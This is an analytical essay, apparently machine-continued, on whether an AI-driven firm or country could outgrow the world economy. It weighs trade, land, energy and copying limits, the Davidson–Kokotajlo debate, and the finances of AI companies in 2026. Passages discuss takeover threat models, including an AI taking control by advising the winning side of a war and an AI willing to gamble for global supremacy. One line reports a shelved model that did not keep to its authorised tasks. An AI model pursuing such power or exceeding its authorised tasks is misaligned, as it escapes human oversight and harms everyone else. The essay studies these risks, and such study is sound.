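UberTool's share of world spending could depend heavily on the few goods it can't make. Suppose it takes over industries that account for 90 percent of spending and leaves the rest, such as live music and personal care, to others. It then raises its output 100-fold relative to theirs. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two groups of goods is 2, UberTool's share of spending rises to 99 percent. If σ is 0.5, its share falls to 8 percent, because its goods have become so cheap that people spend most of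 their money on everything else.

Prices can also move in a leader's favour. Christiano considered a company whose share of the world's resources rises from 0.01 percent to 90 percent because what it has suddenly becomes much more valuable. Skill in AI research might be such a resource. He thought a jump like this fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming, because they would bid up the resource's price beforehand.

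Sales are also an imperfect measure of power. If robots become 100 times cheaper, a leader with 10,000 times as many robots can still use all of them to build factories or weapons. A leader could therefore be physically dominant with well under half of world output, measured in money.

### Countries that grow faster than their customers

Whole countries face a milder version of the same problem. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, modelled a world in which each country specialises in different products. A country that invests more than the others produces more, so the price of its exports falls relative to its imports. It needs imported parts to build new machines, so each machine earns less relative to its cost, and investment slows. The country's growing demand for imports also raises the prices of other countries' exports, which encourages investment there.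 In the long run, all the countries grow at the same rate, even if none of them copies another's technology.

With a σ of 2.6 and exports at 30 percent of income, a tenfold rise in a country's relative capital lowers its export prices by about 59 percent and the return on new capital by about 23 percent. The return falls less because imported parts account for only some of a machine's cost. If the country stopped trading, this effect on the return would disappear.

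To test the model, Acemoglu and Ventura looked at 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. A simple comparison showed no relationship between a country's growth and its export prices. They thought this was because building more of the same machines lowers a country's export prices, while better technology can raise them. Countries that are poor for their levels of schooling and life expectancy tend to catch up by investing, so Acemoglu and Ventura isolated the growth they could predict from a country's being poor in this way. One percentage point of this growth went with a fall of about 0.6 points in export prices relative to import prices, which implies a σ of about 2.6.

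Acemoglu and Ventura advise caution because their sample had few countries and such comparisons are hard to interpret. Without the five oil exporters, the estimate stayed about the same but was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Their evidence applies only partly to UberTool, which would grow through better technology rather than more of the same machines. The price effect also disappears in their model if a country's range of products grows in proportion to its income, which is roughly what UberTool plans to do.

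Even where the effect is strong, it may leave a leader far ahead. If one country becomes able to build twice as much new capital for the same money, then with the figures above its relative income rises about 40-fold before its growth slows to the world's rate. This calculation assumes that the country remains a small part of the world economy, so it can't show whether the country would reach half of world output. Trade has not always kept countries' incomes from diverging. Acemoglu and Ventura note that income gaps between countries widened considerably over the hundred years before 1960, although they changed little between 1960 and 1990.

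### How much an inventor keeps

Buyers get part of the benefit of an invention even when the inventor has no competitors. Suppose σ is 2 and a firm invents a product that costs $1 to make. The most profitable single price is σ/(σ − 1) times the cost, or $2. If the firm sells 100 units, it makes a profit of $100. Most buyers would have paid more than $2, and the difference adds up to $200, so the inventor keeps a third of the total gain. A higher σ raises the inventor's share, but never above half.

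The inventor's share falls much further once others can make the product. Competition lowers the price to $1, buyers take 400 units and gain $400, and the inventor gains nothing. If those amounts are yearly, and the monopoly lasts five years and competition the next 45, the inventor earns $500 out of a total gain of $19,500, or about 2.6 percent. Buyers of British cotton similarly got much of the benefit as the price of cloth fell.

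UberTool could keep more than this by staying ahead for longer or by charging each customer a different price. It would also keep more in an existing market where its cost advantage is only moderate. If other firms can already make the product for $1.50, UberTool can charge just under $1.50 and keep nearly all of the 50 cents it saves. Cutting prices sharply and sharing the gain with buyers is profitable only when its costs are far below everyone else's.

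Or UberTool could make things only for itself. A reader of KatjaGrace's post pointed out that someone who became 10,000 times better at building houses, but built only their own, would add hardly anything to the economy. Likewise, a firm whose robots build more robots for its own use shares none of the gains with customers and doesn't have to lower its prices. Its growth would not show up in its sales until it started selling. It would still need metal, electricity and space for the robots.

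### Land, energy and building time

A firm's contribution to world output is its sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. If UberTool sold every finished product in the world but paid 60 percent of its revenue to mines, power companies and shipping lines, it would produce only 40 percent of world output. To produce more than half, it would have to own its suppliers or buy less from them.

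Land is harder to replace than most inputs. Suppose land makes up 10 percent of a firm's costs and the firm can't get more of it. In the standard formula, where other inputs can partly replace land, a 1,000-fold increase in everything else raises output about 500-fold. If land makes up 30 percent of costs, output rises only about 126-fold. If nothing can replace land, output doesn't rise at all. Landowners who expect the firm to need their land can also raise their prices.

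Energy would be easy to obtain at first. People use about 20 trillion watts, so a team that produces a ten-millionth of world output with average efficiency would need about 2 million watts, as much as a small data centre might use. To produce as much as everyone else at the same efficiency, the team would need another 20 trillion watts, or about 20,000 large power stations. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times that much power from sunlight, but the team would need to build solar panels to capture it, or buy existing power stations from people who are using them.

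The firm faces the same choice with minerals. A new mine often takes more than a decade to open, so a firm that wants to grow within two years has to outbid existing buyers of copper and steel, recycle, or design products that need less of them. Each of these is possible on a small scale, but a firm that wanted half of the world's copper would face a much higher price.

Building time can slow growth even when every material is available. Suppose each factory makes enough equipment every month for one more factory like itself. If new factories could start work at once, their number would double about every three weeks. If each takes a year to build, their growth rate *g* per month has to satisfy

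*g* = *a* × *e*<sup>−12*g*</sup>

where *a* is the number of sets of equipment that each factory makes in a month, because the factories opening today use equipment that a smaller number of factories made a year ago. With *a* at 1, the number of factories doubles every four and a half months. Making equipment ten times as fast only brings this down to 2.4 months. A firm whose tools had become extremely productive would gain more from faster construction than from better machines.

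### Could a country outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on outgrowing the world makes the best recent case that a leader could overcome these obstacles. Davidson assumes that AI and robots will eventually do both mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce still more output, so growth would get faster as the economy grew.

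In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size. If output starts at *Y*<sub>0</sub>, it follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *k* is a constant. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40 and don't trade or copy each other. When the larger has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller has reached only 100. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 98 percent. No economy could follow this curve forever, but the argument needs it to hold only until the leader is far ahead.

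The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone while everyone else traded, the other countries would together form the larger economy and would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it cuts itself off. Davidson thinks the United States might get there through a lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. He seems to mean the ratio of a country's output to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole. Britain never came close to half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

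No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everybody's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its majority and recover its losses in less than two doublings of its output. But this assumes that both sides lose about equally. If a leader with 60 percent of world output fell to a third of its old level while the others fell only to two-thirds of theirs, its share would drop to 43 percent.

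Davidson also considers whether the leader's partners would turn on one another. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of them can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first group. He replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a group of countries together, and that a single country's government could prevent its own citizens from splitting off.

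He is least certain about copying. Just by announcing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, OpenAI made similar systems much easier for others to build. Customers can train their own models on the answers they buy, and engineers can take apart any robot or chip that goes on sale. A leading country could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose money and some of its citizens would object. He thinks it might still forbid them if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies wanted to stay ahead of authoritarian countries.

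AI companies would have a strong reason to sell the use of their systems, because AI could supply plenty of thinking but not factories or physical labor. Davidson expects American AI systems to tell German workers how to make robots in existing German factories. A single AI company could charge enough to keep most of the gain, while competition among several might leave most of it to the German factory owners. Either way, the German government could tax the robots' output because the robots would be in Germany.

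In a discussion of Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued that copying would be far too slow. If AI let the leader make progress at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to become rarer, because AI systems would do the secret work and fewer people would know anything worth stealing. He concluded that even a small country with a lead of months or years could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

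Davidson replied that the people copying would have AI too, and that designing a product from clues should speed up at least as much as designing one from nothing. He conceded that in a very fast scenario, a project six months ahead might have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying with older AI might then fail. But improvement in software has to slow down eventually. When it does, followers will soon have equally good AI, and they can still catch up if building the new factories takes years.

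They therefore disagree mainly about how long it takes to go from very capable AI to an economy full of robots. If it takes six months, as Kokotajlo thinks possible, the leader can have most of the useful machinery before anyone catches up, but a six-month lead gives little advantage if it takes ten years. There is little evidence for either speed, since nobody has seen factories that could double in a few months without human workers.

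A country that got far enough ahead could try to make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so solar power in space could far exceed all the energy generated on Earth. Davidson points out that if countries claimed space in proportion to their output, the leader's share would stay the same, but the others would lose the chance to catch up when technology stopped improving. The leader's share would rise only if getting there first let it claim more than a proportional share.

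### What changes for a firm

Davidson's argument concerns a country because a country starts much closer to half of world output. The United States needs to triple the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's, which takes 1.6 doublings. UberTool, starting at $10 million a year, needs 23 doublings. A country also has land, power stations, an army and the right to decide what its companies may export.

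In the version for a company, the firm first has to get a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else, then secure its position by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules, or sabotaging its rivals. Then it has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before the monopoly ends. Even at $1 trillion a year, it would take 400 years to buy enough to match the roughly $400 trillion that others own, so the firm has to use its machines to build more machines.

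The deadline matters because of learning by doing. If the rest of the world still owns more factories once its AI is as good as the firm's, it will build more of them during the next doubling, learn more from building them, and then grow faster than the firm. Davidson first counted the deadline from when AI could do everything people can, but later counted it from the end of the rapid improvement in software. The later start gives the firm better AI and more time for experiments with robots.

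Davidson now thinks the firm would most plausibly succeed with a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots whose number doubles in about a month at first and then faster. Growing from $250 billion to $400 trillion takes 10.6 doublings. At a steady pace that would take nearly 11 months, longer than the lead, but if the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of capital, it would take only about four. Davidson would still bet against the firm succeeding, though he thinks success is more plausible than he first did.

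Suppliers such as ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could also refuse to help the leader unless it gave them much of the profit, or they could wait six months and work with its closest rival. Kokotajlo thought the firm could buy ASML, hire away its staff, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to build the same machines. Davidson answered that ASML and TSMC already guard against theft by keeping data on machines that aren't connected to the internet, and that much of the important knowledge is in people's heads. Even with very good AI, replacing ASML would take months, which would use up most of the firm's lead.

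A company has some advantages over a country. Its managers can refuse sales that would help competitors, whereas a government has to restrain many separate businesses. Kokotajlo imagines the company selling software, games and drugs to pay for raw materials and labour, while keeping its best machines for itself. Once it had enough robots to grow without outside help, it would no longer need the money. He thought the chance that very advanced AI could design and build tiny self-copying machines within three months was more than 5 percent but less than half, and Davidson accepted the 5 percent. Such machines would remove most of the limits on construction. Without them, the company would have to deal with the outside world for most of its growth.

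### Cortés and Pizarro

Critics of Davidson's German example pointed out that most of the world's land and workers were also outside Europe in 1500, yet the people there did not get most of the gains from trade. European states and companies often took what they wanted by force. A leader that could do the same would not need to outproduce everyone.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Both forces had steel weapons, horses and guns, which their opponents lacked. One reader of KatjaGrace's post gave these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

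Better weapons only partly explain the Spanish conquests. By the time Cortés besieged the Aztec capital, about 98 percent of his army came from local peoples, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Incas had just fought a civil war when the Spanish attacked. Most of the early accounts come from the Spaniards, who had reason to exaggerate what a few brave men had done. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented an exploitative conquest as a just war.

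European diseases, above all smallpox, killed a large part of the population, including many leaders. Even if an epidemic had killed nine people out of ten, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over, so disease can't be the whole explanation. But a state that loses that many people may also lose its chain of command, which can matter more than numbers. In the same period, Portuguese fleets captured important ports around the Indian Ocean without any such epidemic.

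Kokotajlo thinks the local allies make the case a better precedent, because an AI could also find discontented people to work with. It might advise one side in a war and end up controlling the winners. This is a reasonable warning about power, but it has little to do with UberTool. The Spaniards' ships and weapons came from centuries of work by many peoples, and the expeditions did not use them to make better ones. They took over an existing economy, and Mexico's population then collapsed during the century.

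### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

Readers of KatjaGrace's post disagreed about whether the United States' early lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive advantage. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly making more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, had good air defences, and might have responded by occupying the rest of Europe. A third thought that a government would refuse a gamble with even odds of global supremacy or destruction, but that an AI less afraid of losing might take it.

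KatjaGrace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and a small group could hardly have done the same. The bomb project employed more than 100,000 people and depended on American industry. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, also passed details of the American design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely followed it.

The American lead in atomic weapons did not compound, because an atomic bomb is of no use in making another. The United States also did not try to use the lead to take over other countries' production. From 1948 it helped pay to rebuild Western Europe, whose factories went on to compete with American ones.

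Four years was a short time in an economy that took 15 years or more to double. Kokotajlo argues that a lead in AI could be worth far more than its length suggests. At 100 times the normal pace, six months would bring 50 years of progress in weapons, and a modern army would easily defeat one from 50 years earlier. But that progress would be in designs, and the leader would still need time to build the weapons, the same bottleneck that limits its factories.

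### What governments and rivals could do

If a leader's output doubled every month relative to the rest of the economy's, the leader would go from 1 percent of world output to half in less than seven months, leaving little time to pass new laws. However, a firm with 1 percent would already be producing about $1 trillion a year, and the factories and power lines it needed to reach that point would be hard to hide.

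A government's simplest response is a tax. If a firm that doubles every month reinvests all its income and the government takes half, the firm grows half as fast, so 23 doublings take almost four years instead of two. The government also receives as much from the firm's work as the owners do. The firm might still displace the rest of the economy, but its owners would not end up with most of the income. A government could go further by breaking up the company or forcing it to license its technology. Christiano thought that a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

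Davidson expects a company to resist by lobbying, fighting in court, and making the government dependent on its services. The government would still have a strong reason to step in, because a firm that can build factories at that speed can also build weapons. Kokotajlo, who is less optimistic, imagines the leading company persuading its government to combine all the country's AI computers in one project to beat a foreign rival. The other companies would lose their computers, and the leader would in practice take charge.

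Foreign governments have fewer legal powers over a firm, but they can block sales of chips, metals or machinery to it. An embargo works best early, while the firm still depends on outside suppliers. Foreign governments could also sabotage the firm's computers or threaten war. A leading firm might sabotage them in turn, and Kokotajlo thinks it would try if it expected rivals to catch up within six months.

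Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Davidson that nuclear weapons would prevent even a vastly richer country from dominating a nuclear-armed one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't impose its will on either. Nuclear deterrence protects a country's independence but not its share of world output, so Russia could remain free from attack while the leader's economy grew to 1,000 times the size of its own. A reply in the same discussion was that a country so far ahead would eventually be able to destroy or intercept the other side's missiles, and deterrence would then fail too.

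Fear of that outcome could lead a rival to act before the leader was ready. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers governments that race to build an AI far more capable than people because they expect it to give them a decisive military advantage. If rivals believe this too, and care most about their own survival, they have a strong reason to stop the leader, by war if necessary. The paper treats this as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it can be confident that the other is holding back too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. The possibility of secret projects makes confidence in a rival's restraint much harder to achieve, because a government can't take the rival's word that it has stopped.

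## Today's AI companies as candidates

UberTool planned to sell almost nothing until it could enter most industries at once. The leading AI companies also use their own tools to make better ones, but they usually sell each new version within months. Those sales have made them far larger than Hanson's imaginary start-up. Anthropic's revenue run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

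### Models the public cannot use

Anthropic keeps its Mythos models from the general public. METR tested an early one in March 2026, and Anthropic gave selected organisations access to let them fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June it said it would give access to about 150 more organisations, in fields such as power, water and health care (Askayo 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). By then it had kept the model from the public for at least two months.

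Since then, the restriction has become more about who may use a model than when. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes as variants of the same underlying model. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research.

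Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests. A successor, GPT-6.2, was on sale by the end of November.

Governments can also interrupt access to AI models. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), a software executive recalls a summer 2026 order to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's top models. Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone.

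None of these restrictions was part of a plan to undersell other industries. But a company can usually keep using a model it withholds from others, so a delay for safety can give it some of the private use that UberTool wanted. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised at the company's stock-market listing in November to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment. A slower release would leave rivals less to copy, but slower training would let them catch up.

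### Safe Superintelligence

The start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a closer match for UberTool. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. SSI said it would release no products until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform experts in nearly every field.

Safe Superintelligence had about 20 employees in early 2025, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. The company discouraged employees from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles, and job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocked signals. Investors were putting in about $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, six times that of the previous September.

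In July 2026 the chip designer Nvidia bought a stake in SSI. The companies did not disclose its size, but The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* (2026) relays a report that it was worth several billion dollars. SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion and its staff at more than 50. It also reported that investors were pressing for a product and that a launch might be close, but SSI has not confirmed one.

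The Insider describes SSI as part of a wave of new laboratories that hope to succeed with ideas the large developers have missed. SSI's ideas concern neglected aspects of how the human brain works. Secrecy helps more with an unusual idea than with a familiar one, because rivals may not know it is worth trying.

SSI's secrecy has limits, though. Nvidia, which also supplies SSI's competitors, agreed to invest only after getting "rare access" to SSI's research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). SSI previously used Google's chips, and Google's parent company is also an investor in SSI.

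A tenfold increase in SSI's computing power in a year, or about 3.3 doublings, would not show that its tools are compounding, because investors are paying for the increase. SSI has published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether its software speeds up its own research. Engelbart's laboratory left the same gap in the evidence, although SSI has far more money and its plan depends much more on secrecy.

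### What sales make possible

Companies that sell their models get money and feedback that SSI gives up. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). (An S-1 is the document a company files with American regulators before first selling shares to the public.) The blogger Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, by the end of June, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Customers had therefore paid for most of its spending.

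Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of this went to the company itself. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that business partners invested another $26 billion.

If Anthropic now stopped selling and followed UberTool's plan, its money would last a little over two years, before any wages. Its June holdings and the new money total about $237 billion. It has committed to spending $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and about $381 billion more by the end of 2030. The two-year estimate assumes the later payments are spread evenly.

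Anthropic's shareholders could not easily prevent this. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), although a separate trust can elect most of the board. But customers would take their money to competitors, which would spend some of it on catching up.

### Claude's share of the research

Zvi reads Anthropic's S-1 as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot "close the loop". In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

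Even if that 26 percent took no time at all and the other 74 percent were unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's total contribution could be larger, because it also helps with work that people lead. More directly, Anthropic found that AI has not yet caused a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress.

Software development has always had slow steps besides writing code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, but human review had already become the bottleneck by June.

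OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

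The companies made all of these measurements themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work in its index, and both companies benefit when investors believe their research is speeding up. The companies also have the best access to the evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. One such benchmark tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. The success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one.

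Anthropic's accounts are also inconclusive. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was about 13 times that of the same period in 2025, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high. Its staff grew 2.7-fold in a year. Revenue therefore grew much faster than the main inputs, but this could be because customers found more uses for Claude, even if Anthropic was improving it no faster than before.

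The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future that Anthropic thinks it is already moving towards, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Such a gain would give UberTool an advantage over everyone else, but Anthropic sells its tool, so its customers and competitors could make the same gain.

### How long the leader stays ahead

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, the top position among models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

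Ranking AI companies can exaggerate small differences between their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) scores models by which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means people would choose its answer about 53 percent of the time. They would choose it about 61 percent of the time over an answer from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had 1,424 points. These scores may not reflect a large difference in research ability, because most people's questions don't require it.

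Customers can switch models as quickly as the rankings change. OpenAI's share of combined business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic models rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 appeared in September, then fell back to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). These figures come from OpenRouter, a service that makes switching between models easy, so they probably exaggerate how readily most businesses change suppliers.

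The gap between public releases may understate a company's private lead. Suppose the leader uses a model privately for five months before releasing it, and its nearest follower does so for two. If the follower releases its model four months after the leader, it finished building that model seven months after the leader did. The two gaps are equal only when both companies wait equally long. Outsiders rarely know how long a finished model has been in use, so Epoch AI's figures can't rule out a much longer private lead.

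Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That is longer than the usual gap between public models but much shorter than Britain's lead of several decades.

### Ten or eleven doublings

The table compares revenue with a world output of $100 trillion, the round figure used in earlier calculations. Actual output is now somewhat higher, and using it would add about a quarter of a doubling.

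| What to count | Amount a year | Share of world output | Doublings of the ratio to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.08% | 10.3 |
| Anthropic's revenue less computing costs | About $35 billion | 0.035% | 11.5 |
| OpenAI's revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.05% | 11.0 |
| Both companies' revenue | $131 billion | 0.13% | 9.6 |

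Revenue overstates these companies' own contribution to world output, or value added, because much of it pays for other firms' work. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than half of its $33.2 billion in revenue. The second row of the table is based on the assumption that Anthropic bought all of this, and nothing else, from other firms.

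The difference was even larger at OpenAI in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises a leaked financial statement that shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft. OpenAI may have paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Statisticians count some of a company's research as an investment that it produces for itself, so OpenAI's official value added would be higher than this comparison suggests.

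Accounting rules can also change reported revenue without any change in sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic might report $100 or $80. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) criticised Anthropic for using the larger, gross figure. OpenAI's reported run rate fell from $70 billion in September to about $50 billion in October because, according to Freedom Bunker, the higher number included its partners' gross revenue.

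These corrections matter less to the UberTool scenario than the pace of growth. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, doubling about every two months. Its doubling time was then nearly seven months until the end of September, and just over five months in October. At October's pace, its run rate would reach half of world output in about four and a half years, if its prices held up and nothing else slowed it. OpenAI's revenue did not grow in October and November.

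If Anthropic kept growing at its October pace for four months, its share of world output would rise from 0.08 to 0.14 percent. To reach half of world output in that time, its ratio to the rest of the economy would have to double every 12 days. Even with a hidden lead of seven months, the ratio would have to double every three weeks.

### Chips, electricity and other people's money

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports possible further payments of $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount. OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

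Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. It relies on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that major cloud providers could favour their own models. It also rents computers from SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. That is $37 billion a year, or nearly half of Anthropic's October run rate.

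The chips come mostly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make, including Micron in the United States. An earthquake or a conflict with China could interrupt supplies, and no improvement in Claude's code would replace them quickly.

Scarce computing has already affected Anthropic's profits. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing.

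Electricity is another limit. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this. Winning over people who don't want a data centre nearby takes longer than ordering generators. The Korea Times writes that AI arguably helped politicians sceptical of data centres in the American midterm elections.

Anthropic also depends on a few cloud providers and large customers for much of its revenue. About 48 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers, and its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter. If Amazon or Google stopped offering Claude, Anthropic would lose sales as well as computing capacity.

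Anthropic's suppliers have little reason to abandon it, because they own part of it. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft all took part in the $26 billion investment in November. Hanson's list of factors includes this kind of shared ownership. Amodei and the other founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic, so if it came to produce most of the world's output, most of its profits would go to other shareholders.

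### The companies on the six conditions

The last column gives an observation that would change the score in UberTool's favour.

| Condition | Anthropic and OpenAI | SSI | What would change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Unproven: AI does more of the work, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of progress | Unknown | Outside evaluators find that research keeps speeding up without more staff or computers |
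| Generality | Partly met: the models serve many industries, but coding and office work lead | Unknown: no product | A company uses its AI to produce physical goods more cheaply than established firms |
| Self-sufficiency | Not met | Not met: it needs investors and Nvidia's chips | A company makes most of its own chips, memory and power |
| Exclusivity | Weak: public leads last weeks or months | Better protected, though Nvidia has seen the research | One company's best private model stays more than a year ahead |
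| Room to grow | Partly met: plenty of money, but slow construction | Limited by its funding | New data centres and factories take weeks to build |
| Rivalry | Weak: customers, suppliers and shareholders gain too | Untested | A leader stops selling its best models and competes with its former customers |

Anthropic's research index could provide early evidence on compounding. The ratio of work led by Claude to work led by people rose 35-fold, from about 0.01 in February to 0.35 in August. Another 35-fold rise would take Claude's share above 90 percent by February 2027. Two measurements are a poor basis for a forecast, and the last few percent may be the hardest. But if Claude led nearly all the research and progress still had not doubled, the limit would probably be computing power, experiments or human review.

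Outsiders would find a long private lead harder to detect, because a company could keep releasing ordinary models while using much better ones itself. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If those evaluators can publish when each company first used its best model, others could compare private leads directly. A company as secretive as SSI could still be ahead without appearing in the comparison.
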